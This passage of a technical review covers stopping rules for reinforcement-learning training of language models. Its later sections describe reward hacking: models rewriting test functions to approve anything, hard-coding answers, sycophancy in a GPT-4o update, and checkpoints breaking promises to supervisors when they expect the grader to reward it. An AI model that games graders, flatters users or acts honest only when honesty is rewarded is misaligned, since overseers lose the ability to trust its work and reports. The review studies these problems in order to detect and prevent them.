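VinePPO, described in Zhang's survey, uses the original reward to assign credit to each step. It samples $K$ continuations from the policy at an intermediate point in an answer and takes their average reward as the value of that point. If 2 of 8 continuations sampled before a step succeed, and 6 of 8 sampled after it do, the step gets a credit of +0.5. Sampling adds noise and takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't introduce another measure of quality. A critic, which is a network trained to predict this value, takes less computation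 to run but is a proxy with its own errors.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether four methods could improve a model that starts with no successes: a variant of GRPO, VinePPO, rewards for progress as judged by a second model, and an objective that encourages varied answers. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph with 10 branches of 10 nodes each, which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never managed. All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO took about five times as long per training step, and five times as much training did not help. VinePPO credits a reasoning step by how much it changes the success rate of sampled continuations, so when every continuation fails, no step gets credit. On a graph with 3 branches of 3 nodes each, where the model began at about 20%, all four methods succeeded, and VinePPO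 needed fewer training steps than the GRPO variant.

The progress rewards also failed, which shows that learning may not have started even when the signal is dense. The second model could solve the hard graphs 65% or 85% of the time, depending on the version, so its judgements gave a non-zero signal for 50–60% of steps. Trained on this signal, the policy filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the second model was too different from the policy for its judgements to be useful.

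With no change to the algorithm, the model learned to solve the hard graphs when it was trained on an equal mixture of those and easier graphs with 5 branches of 5 nodes. Graphs with only 2 branches, or with branches of only 2 nodes, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts, such as exploring just two branches, that fail on the hard graphs. In these failed runs the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Under a saturation rule, these runs would have counted as finished, but separate curves for each kind of graph would have shown that the model had made no progress on the hard ones. Sun and colleagues similarly compared two preparatory families of problems of about equal difficulty. One led to near-complete mastery of HAS and the other to a low plateau, apparently because only the first required the same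 kind of pattern matching as HAS.

### Ending failing rollouts early

A third way to save computation is to stop a single answer once it has gone wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, do this during PPO training with two signals. One is regret, the gap between the log-probability of the policy's favourite next token and that of the token it actually sampled. ESPO rescales this gap and smooths it over the answer to get a running score $z_t$. The other is a critic's estimate $V$ of the reward still to come. It ends the rollout when

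$$z_t > m \cdot \max(V, 0.2),$$

and gives it a reward of −1. The multiplier $m$ adjusts itself so that about a quarter of rollouts end this way. An answer that the critic considers promising may therefore contain more surprising choices before ESPO cuts it off.

Over 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO generated 22% fewer tokens than PPO and scored slightly higher on three mathematics benchmarks, including 46.3% against 45.3% on AIME 2024. Cutting the same share of rollouts at random scored only 42.4%, so the choice of where to cut matters. On average, 2.7% of the rollouts in a batch would have ended correctly but were cut off. ESPO misses confident mistakes, because a policy that strongly prefers a wrong step has almost no regret.

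ESPO reduces the compute needed for each step, and so for waiting through a plateau, but it doesn't determine how long the run should last. It may also make the training reward harder to interpret. If the policy became right 90% of the time and the controller still cut a quarter of all rollouts, at least 15% of rollouts would be correct answers that received −1. On a task with very rare successes, the critic would predict failure almost everywhere, so the rule would cut rollouts most readily when a single unusual answer is most valuable. Li and colleagues switch the rule off until the critic's loss settles, but a critic that has seen only failures can quickly settle on predicting zero. A developer who uses ESPO should therefore judge the run by complete, uncut answers to held-out problems, and should probably leave the rule off until successes are common.

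## The KL penalty: how it moves or hides the stopping point

A run can also level off while the prompts still provide a signal, because the KL penalty cancels the reward. Both the penalty and the stopping time limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. In a simple model they are interchangeable, so changing the penalty also changes the right time to stop.

### Two ways to choose a point on one path

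Take a single prompt with a finite set of possible answers, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$. The penalised objective is largest for the policy

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood. A smaller $\beta$ makes the update stronger.

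To see how training gets there, start from the gradient. Wang and colleagues show that it reinforces each answer in proportion to its reward minus its own share of the penalty, $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$. Mirror ascent, an idealised training method with step size $\eta$, turns this quantity into a multiplier on the answer's probability:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]\Big).$$

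Suppose that after $t$ steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(s_t r)$ for some number $s_t$. Substituting this into the update gives a policy of the same form, with $s_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)s_t + \eta$. Training starts at the reference policy, where $s_0 = 0$, so

$$s_t = \frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^t}{\beta}.$$

As long as $\eta\beta$ is below 1, $s_t$ rises towards the penalised optimum, $1/\beta$. Without a penalty, $s_t$ equals $\eta t$ and grows without bound. Every run therefore follows the same path, and $\beta$ affects only the speed and the end point. Stopping an unpenalised run after $t$ steps gives the same policy as training to convergence with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$.

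In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.100 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

The next table follows an unpenalised run with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Step | $s$ | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
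| 10 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 3 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 4 | 2.66 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 5 | 4.17 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 60 | 6 | 5.44 | 1.79 | −0.60 |

The true reward peaks at 0.49 when $s$ is about 2.84 and falls back to zero when $s$ is about 4.6, while the proxy reward keeps rising. A KL penalty affects whether and when the run reaches that peak.

| $\beta$ | $s$ at which the run levels off | Steps to the peak | True reward in the end |
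|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 28 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 33 | −0.99 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 42 | −0.19 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 63 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | never reached | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | never reached | 0.22 |

The dividing line is $\beta = 1/2.84$, or about 0.35. With a stronger penalty, the run levels off short of the peak, however long it trains. With a weaker one, it passes the peak later than an unpenalised run would, and the developer still has to stop it. Near the dividing line, the stopping time hardly matters: at $\beta = 0.3$, a run left to finish ends only 0.04 below the peak. But finding such a value of $\beta$ takes the same knowledge of the true reward as finding the right step to stop at.

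### Why a neural network can leave the path

Mirror ascent raises the exploit's log-probability twice as fast as the good answer's, relative to the useless one, because the exploit's reward is twice as high, even though the exploit is a hundred times rarer. In ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax with one score per answer, by contrast, the gradient for each score is proportional to that answer's current probability, so the good answer's score grows 47 times as fast as the exploit's at the start of the example.

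The good answer therefore takes over first, and the average true reward passes 0.99 long before the exploit becomes common. The optimum has an average true reward of at most 0.49 at every penalty strength, so in this version stopping early is far better than penalising. If the exploit had started out more common than the good answer, ordinary gradient ascent would have favoured the exploit instead.

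A language model also departs from the path because it uses the same weights for every prompt and learns only from the answers it happens to sample. A penalised run and an early-stopped run can therefore end at the same KL divergence but give quite different answers.

### The penalty in practice

Gao and colleagues derived their law from runs without a KL penalty, but they also tested several penalty strengths, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping would.

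The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. That can't happen on the path above, where each divergence has only one proxy score. A developer comparing proxy scores at equal divergence would have preferred the penalised run, though its gold score was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slowed the drift even in runs without an explicit penalty. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues did not know why.

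Citing this work, *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that using an explicit KL penalty instead of stopping at a KL threshold probably makes little difference. The threshold is more practical in that the developer can monitor the KL without any true rewards, although choosing the threshold still requires some.

However, a small divergence does not guarantee safety. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not help when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough to ignore. Suppose a worthless answer has a probability of one in a million, and a fault in the scorer gives it a reward of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average proxy reward but only 0.08 nats of divergence, for a penalty of 0.008 at $\beta = 0.1$.

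Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026) that how much a penalty helps also depends on the scorer. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, scoring answers either with fixed rules that used the answer key or with a language model that saw the right answer and gave a mark from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy after training.

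| Scorer | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With rule-based rewards, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points, but with a language model as judge, it kept the larger model from collapsing. The penalty strength of 0.05 was taken from other experiments and not tuned further, so a better setting might have lowered the score less. The comparison also leaves out an unpenalised run stopped at its best point. With the judge, the smaller model's accuracy peaked early and then fell as it learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, so stopping early might have prevented some of the drop.

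### When the penalty causes the plateau

At the penalised optimum, $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ is the same for every answer. Better answers still get more reward, but the penalty exactly cancels the difference, so the policy stops changing. For a reward of 1 or 0, this happens when the log-odds of a right answer have risen by $1/\beta$, which is 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. The reward curve then flattens as if training were finished, even if the model could learn much more.

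A developer can remove this limit by replacing the reference policy with a copy of the current policy. The divergence and the penalty are then zero until the policy moves again. On the path above, each reset lets the run advance by another $1/\beta$.

Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA have used resets to keep runs going for thousands of steps, a method they call ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and consisted of eight runs in sequence:

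1. The first run improved the model, then became unstable, and validation scores fell. When the researchers extended it, the score on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, dropped sharply.
2. They replaced the reference policy, cleared the optimiser's state and resumed with the same settings. Validation scores started to rise again.
3. They added the instruction-following data and trained until the answers suddenly grew longer, because the model was repeating itself and failing to stop.
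4. In runs four and five they penalised answers that did not end properly. Progress levelled off towards the end.
5. In runs six and seven they doubled the number of answers per prompt to 32 and reset twice more. Scores rose again.
6. In the last run they doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens, which brought small gains on hard mathematics and larger ones elsewhere.

A falling or stalled validation score, or a sudden jump in KL divergence, triggered a reset. An ordinary patience rule would have ended training at the first of these. With resets, training continued, and the final model beat its starting point by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format, since the original model had failed even easy puzzles because of formatting. The validation set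 also included parts of the benchmarks used for the final scores, which probably inflates the results a little.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that a model trained for 3,000 steps outperformed an earlier one trained for 2,000. The new recipe resets the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence jumps or validation performance stalls.

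These runs show that a plateau or a sudden drop need not be final, but they don't establish that the penalty caused either one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the KL term comes to dominate the loss and shrinks the updates. A dominant KL term is weak evidence of smaller updates, because the advantages in GRPO's loss largely cancel out even when the updates are large. Their $\beta$ was also only 0.0001. In the simple model, a penalty that weak would balance a right-or-wrong reward only after the log-odds had risen by 10,000 nats.

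The divergence estimate offers another possible explanation. For each token, it includes the ratio of the token's reference probability to its current probability. If the policy samples a token whose current probability is 10,000 times lower than its reference probability, that token alone adds about 10,000 to the sum. Even after multiplication by 0.0001, this is as large as a typical advantage. A few such tokens could cause a jump in the measured divergence and a disruptive update, and a reset would remove these large ratios.

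Clearing the optimiser's state may also have helped. The ProRL v2 recipe leaves that state in place, so clearing it is apparently not essential, but neither source compares the two procedures. A developer can run a cleaner test by branching the run at the plateau, with a new reference in one branch and the old reference in the other, and keeping everything else the same, including the optimiser's state. If only the branch with the new reference improves on held-out tasks, the penalty was holding the run back.

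Resets don't delay the stopping point indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of ProRL steps, gains shrank and performance stagnated or even began to fall. NVIDIA's next approach, BroRL, increases the number of rollouts.

### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If resets only loosened the penalty, a smaller $\beta$ from the start would work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues prove that $k$ stages trained to their optimum with penalty $\beta$, each starting from a fresh reference, end at the same policy as one long run with penalty $\beta/k$. They then tested whether this holds in real runs. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and a large reward model served as the true scorer, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The table shows how often the model's summary scored higher than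 the one in the dataset.

| Policy | Fixed reference | Reset every 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed $\beta$ worked as well as the resets. Lowering $\beta$ in stages, to $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$ and so on, did better than a constant penalty but still worse than the resets. In one comparison, a run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ and a run without them at $\beta = 0.06$ had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, as the theory predicts. The true reward was much higher with resets, so it was impossible to tell from the proxy reward which run was better.

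These runs also give better evidence than ProRL that a penalty can cause a plateau, because the penalties in these runs were strong enough to matter. In each stage the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. Ackermann and colleagues found it important to keep training at that point. The gradients shrank only after the reward had stalled, and as they shrank, the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. The researchers attribute this to the policy settling in a region where small changes to an answer hardly change its score, and they argue that exploits tend to lie outside such regions. A patience rule based on the reward would have ended each stage just before the proxy's accuracy improved.

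The advantage of resets did not carry over fully to a second task, AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Early stopping based on the training win rate ended these runs. The smallest model scored 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with an ordinary KL penalty, the middle one 27.1% and 27.6%, and the largest 49.2% and 52.8%. A direct penalty on the size of the gradient beat both methods at all three sizes. Resets also need many more gradient steps than a single stage of training. With the middle-sized model and an ordinary KL penalty, the stopping time ranged from 20 to 41 minutes across three repetitions of the whole pipeline, so a run length tuned once may not suit the next run of the same method.

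### Continuing from the peak

In *ARMOR* (July 2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, using a plain check of the final answer as the reward. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at step 140 and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. The same check produced both scores, so the model was failing to generalise from its training problems, and ordinary early stopping found the peak.

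The researchers then tested whether a KL penalty could keep the run improving. They resumed from step 140, with that checkpoint as the reference policy, and tried four values of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, only later. With $\beta = 1$, it stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original model as the reference instead, accuracy fell rapidly.

They blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so it penalizes the policy for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference, but barely for no longer giving answers that the reference often gave. Suppose the reference solves a problem by two methods equally often and the policy drops one of them. As the dropped method becomes rarer, the usual divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the opposite divergence, which averages over the reference's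 answers, grows without limit. In the experiments, too, a stronger penalty reduced the usual divergence sharply and the opposite one much less.

Instead of using a KL penalty, ARMOR includes one correct answer from the reference policy in each group of rollouts, which reinforces methods that the policy might otherwise lose. It also optimises a weighted mixture of the policy and the reference instead of the policy alone, which permits larger changes to answers to which the reference assigns high probability. The table compares the best ordinary checkpoint with the result of continuing under ARMOR.

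| Model and algorithm | Peak step | AIME 2024 at the peak | Additional steps | AIME 2024 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 140 | 37.1% | 200 | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 70 | 37.0% | 220 | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 230 | 39.8% | 240 | 41.6% |

QAE is a variant that compares each reward with a quantile of its group instead of the mean. The reported checkpoints were also chosen using AIME 2024, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. On AIME 2025, which was not used to choose them, the gains were 2.9, 6.4 and 0.2 points.

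The model could therefore improve past the validation peak with a different training method. Finding the peak still mattered, because when ARMOR started from step 200, after accuracy had dropped, the model recovered but reached a clearly lower maximum than it did from step 140. Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps also gave better results than keeping it fixed. The extra sampling from the reference takes more computation, and the developer has to choose the reset schedule by hand.

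### The case for a fixed reference

Verma uses the term reference drift for runs in which the divergence from the reference climbs without limit and the reward rises while a held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma prefers to keep the original model as the reference, raise $\beta$ to at least 0.001, or stop earlier. When the divergence jumps and the held-out score drops, Verma's monitoring rule is to stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas the ProRL recipe calls for a new reference.

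Verma argues that resetting the reference changes what the divergence measures. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, each new reference weakens that protection. The three-answer example shows how much a reset can hide. Suppose the developer trains with $\beta = 1$, lets each stage reach its optimum and then replaces the reference.

| Stage | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model | True reward |
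|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 2.66 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 4.17 | −0.19 |

The first two resets help. The fourth stage does damage, yet the divergence from the current reference barely changes, and in the fifth stage it falls. A developer who uses resets should therefore keep a copy of the original model and continue measuring divergence from it. Choosing how many stages to run also becomes a stopping decision.

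Whether to reset the reference model or keep it fixed depends on how far the developer trusts the held-out score. If the answer key is sound and the validation tasks are broad, a harmful reset will lower the score, and the developer can undo it. If the reward comes from a learned model and there is no independent scorer, the fixed reference may be the only protection, and removing it to get past a plateau is risky. Even a sound score does not measure abilities that the validation tasks leave out.

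### Which score to validate

A developer can track three quantities on held-out prompts: the raw reward from the training scorer, that reward minus the KL penalty, and a task score from a more trusted scorer. Each can be highest at a different checkpoint. In the unpenalised run from the example, with a checkpoint saved every 10 steps up to step 60, the best checkpoint by each measure is as follows.

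| Quantity used to choose | Checkpoint chosen | True reward there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proxy reward | Step 60 | −0.60 |
| Penalised reward, $\beta = 0.2$ | Step 50 | −0.19 |
| Penalised reward, $\beta = 0.5$ | Step 20 | 0.40 |
| True reward | Step 30 | 0.48 |

The penalised reward always peaks at $s = 1/\beta$, which is 5 for $\beta = 0.2$ and 2 for $\beta = 0.5$. It contains no information about the true reward, so where it peaks depends only on the developer's choice of $\beta$. If training uses the same $\beta$, the penalised reward never falls on this path, and both it and the raw reward are highest at the last checkpoint.

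The penalised reward is also hard to compare over time. When the reference is reset to the current policy, the penalty drops to zero although the weights have not changed. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the score of the same policy at $s = 2$ would jump from 0.26 to 0.50, and a patience rule would record this as a new best. Changing $\beta$ also changes the score of an unchanged policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that developers often adjust $\beta$ during a run to hold the divergence near a target. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower the penalised reward of the step-30 policy from 0.58 to 0.17. To compare penalised rewards, a developer has to recompute them for all checkpoints with the same $\beta$ and the same reference.

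Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that early RLHF methods subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, while training for reasoning often puts it in the loss. A curve labelled "reward" may therefore include the penalty in one training program and leave it out in another.

The task score should determine when to stop and which checkpoint to keep, since it comes closest to the true reward. The raw reward and the divergence from the original model help explain why a run has levelled off. If both are flat and prompts still produce a mixture of good and bad answers, the penalty may be holding the policy in place, and the two-branch test is worth running. If the raw reward is flat while the divergence keeps growing, the policy is changing without gaining reward, and there is little reason to loosen the penalty.

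Task scores can also move in opposite directions. When Huang, Wu and colleagues continued the QAE run, the average on mathematics rose by 1.7 points, but scores on science questions and general knowledge fell by 1.8 and 1.2. A developer who cares about all three has to decide how to weight them before the run starts, or the choice of checkpoint will depend on whichever benchmark looks best.

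## Stopping before the model learns to exploit its reward

Even a trusted task score measures only what its tasks test. It can rise while the model learns to flatter users, tamper with tests or work out what the grader rewards. If no validation task measures such behaviour, the developer can't tell from the score that training should stop. One laboratory dealt with this by fixing the length of the risky stage in advance, and researchers have begun to predict, before a run starts, when it will go wrong.

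### Two decisions at laboratories

DeepSeek trained R1, the general-purpose counterpart of R1-Zero, in several stages. The last reinforcement stage took 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 used preference-based rewards. The revised R1 paper explains that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. With the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

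DeepSeek set a fixed limit of 400 steps for one reward, within a longer run that also used other rewards, so it didn't have to detect a peak during that stage. But a developer can choose a sensible limit only after seeing a similar run go wrong, and 400 steps may be too many with a different reward model or a higher learning rate.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The Nuanced Perspective's *Reinforcement Learning 101* reports that the model had started to approve wrong answers, mirror users' opinions and open with flattery. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and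 released the update.

The user trial was a held-out measurement, with new people and new conversations. It failed because users' approval was also part of the reward, so flattery could raise both the reward and the trial result. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty as compression. A scorer reduces many qualities to one number, so a sound answer and a merely pleasing one can get the same score, and no stopping rule based on that score can then distinguish them.

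### How quickly an exploit takes over

A test for the unwanted behaviour helps, but the behaviour can spread faster than a patience rule reacts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, gives an equation for this, borrowed from population genetics. Let $h$ be the share of rollouts that show a behaviour and $L$ its log-odds, $\log\big(h/(1-h)\big)$. Under GRPO,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, h(1-h).$$

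Here $g$ is the behaviour's selective advantage, or how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. The researchers treated the product $\kappa\eta$ as a single constant for the training recipe and fitted it to one run. They predicted later behaviour more accurately from selective advantage and prevalence before reinforcement learning than from that prevalence alone.

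The share $h$ then grows in proportion to $h^2(1-h)^2$, the same form as in Rad and colleagues' equation for a noisy verifier. In the invented example below, a hack appears in 1% of rollouts at the start, $g$ stays constant, and the time scale is set so that the hack appears in half of rollouts at step 200.

| Step | Share of rollouts that hack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 95 | 2% |
| 154 | 5% |
| 175 | 10% |
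| 200 | 50% |
| 225 | 90% |

The hack appears in 10% of rollouts after 175 steps and in 90% only 50 steps later. A developer who measures honest accuracy every 20 steps and stops after two clear declines would probably stop at step 220, since the hack is in 12% of rollouts at step 180, 50% at step 200 and 88% at step 220. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but even the one from step 160 hacks 6% of the time. If the validation score counts hacked answers as correct, the developer won't see a decline.

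### Predicting the onset before the run

A prediction made before training avoids this delay because it doesn't depend on a visible change in the run's curves. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) tries to predict the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack.

The models trained on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In the main set-up, the prompt named a function, `run_tests()`, that would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. A model could write its own version that approved anything and earn the full reward. In a second set-up, a model could earn the full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. A detector labelled every rollout as correct, hacking or other.

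The simulator tracks the probabilities of these three outcomes for each problem and ignores the network's weights:

1. It starts from the outcomes of answers sampled before training.
2. At each step, it takes the problems that the planned run would use and draws random outcomes for them.
3. It converts the rewards into advantages, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch, because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacking likelier on others.

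The update in the last step is, apart from some smoothing,

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\odot\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t,$$

where $\Delta_t$ holds the changes in log-odds since the start, for each problem and behaviour, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The terms $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the sampled outcomes and on influences between problems that the simulator learns from real reference runs. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds new ones.

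Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the onset in the 4-billion-parameter version under eight recipes, which varied in learning rate, problem order and number of rollouts. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the onset in other real runs of the same recipe.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
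|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the early-onset estimate | 7.9% | 8.3% |

Real runs can predict onset less accurately than the simulator because onset varies a lot between repeats of the same recipe, so the median of five repeats is noisy. One recipe contributes an error of zero to both averages, probably because its runs ended before hacking reached half of the rollouts. In such cases, the paper counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

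The last row matters most for a step budget. It measures error in predicting the step by which only a fifth of runs have reached onset, and it penalises late predictions more than early ones. On this measure, the simulator was barely better than five real runs, and for the recipe with 32 rollouts per problem it was much worse (14.4% against 3.8%). A developer who needs a safe budget should therefore set it well below the predicted onset.

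The margin also has to account for how onset is defined. Half of the rollouts already hack the reward at onset, so training until then produces a policy that often hacks. The same simulator could predict when hacking reaches 5%, but Deng and colleagues tested only the 50% threshold.

Prediction saves computation mainly when a developer wants to compare many recipes. The 10 reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. The simulator also needed about a million answers from the larger model to estimate its starting behaviour, roughly 20 times as many as that model generated in a typical run. After that, each simulation takes almost no computation.

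### What delays the onset

Deng and colleagues found that the simpler method of setting the budget by how often the starting model hacks does not work well, since some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach onset. One possible reason, based on the Beam equation, is that a rare hack with a large advantage can overtake a common one with a small advantage. In the hard-coding set-up, faulty solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first. Openly hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate.

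Hacking began earlier with more rollouts per problem. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of being a hack, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. A lone hack among failures also gets a larger advantage in the bigger group, 7.9 instead of 3.9. Larger groups help a model find its first correct answer on a hard problem in the same way, so a change that shortens a plateau can also shorten the time before hacking.

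Training on easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in the run, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

They used the simulator to pick four promising orders from a set designed by hand to delay hacking, and then trained real models on them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. Only one of those ordinary orders was random, so the average doesn't show how much was gained over a random order.

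With the later onset, honest accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms, which would turn 40% into about 42%. If the extra steps add so little, a developer might do almost as well by ending an ordinary run much earlier.

The predictions cover only hacks that the detector recognises and that occurred in the reference runs. The experiments also used two planted loopholes, two sizes of one model family and a shared pool of problems. A developer would most want a warning when a new kind of exploit appears halfway through a large run, but the simulator's three categories do not cover that case.

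### Reward-seeking across one run

Some changes during training produce no hack that could be detected. A model may do what its developers want because it expects the grader to reward that. It will then behave exactly like a model that shares the developers' aims until the grader rewards something that conflicts with them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research measured it at four checkpoints of a run that produced versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

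To create a conflict, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, while the other learned the reverse. The documents described only preferences, never how models behaved. If both copies then followed the grader in ordinary programming tasks, they counted this as reward-seeking.

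They measured the gap in log-odds between the copies for three points of coding style and every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law), which took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints weren't simply absorbing the documents better.

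A second test measured honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the second column, the late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one. If a developer validated honesty in a setting where the model expected honesty to earn reward, early stopping would keep the late checkpoint, even though its honesty depends far more on the grader. A useful validation set would need to vary what the model believes about grading.

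Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a similar result from Anthropic, where Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most hackable tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

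Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during a run could give early warning of reward hacking. Their evidence comes from testing models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b (an open OpenAI model), compared with 33 for the original. But they compared finished models and have not tested the warning during training. Measuring the gap would also require extra fine-tuning at every checkpoint, so a developer could do it only occasionally.

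These results don't identify a step at which to stop. The trend comes from four checkpoints of one run and shows no threshold beyond which the model became unsafe. Stopping earlier would also have meant the model learned less. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Reward-seeking may depend on the model or on the amount and kind of training. The measurement could also have failed, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their documents work and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

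### Why such traits spread

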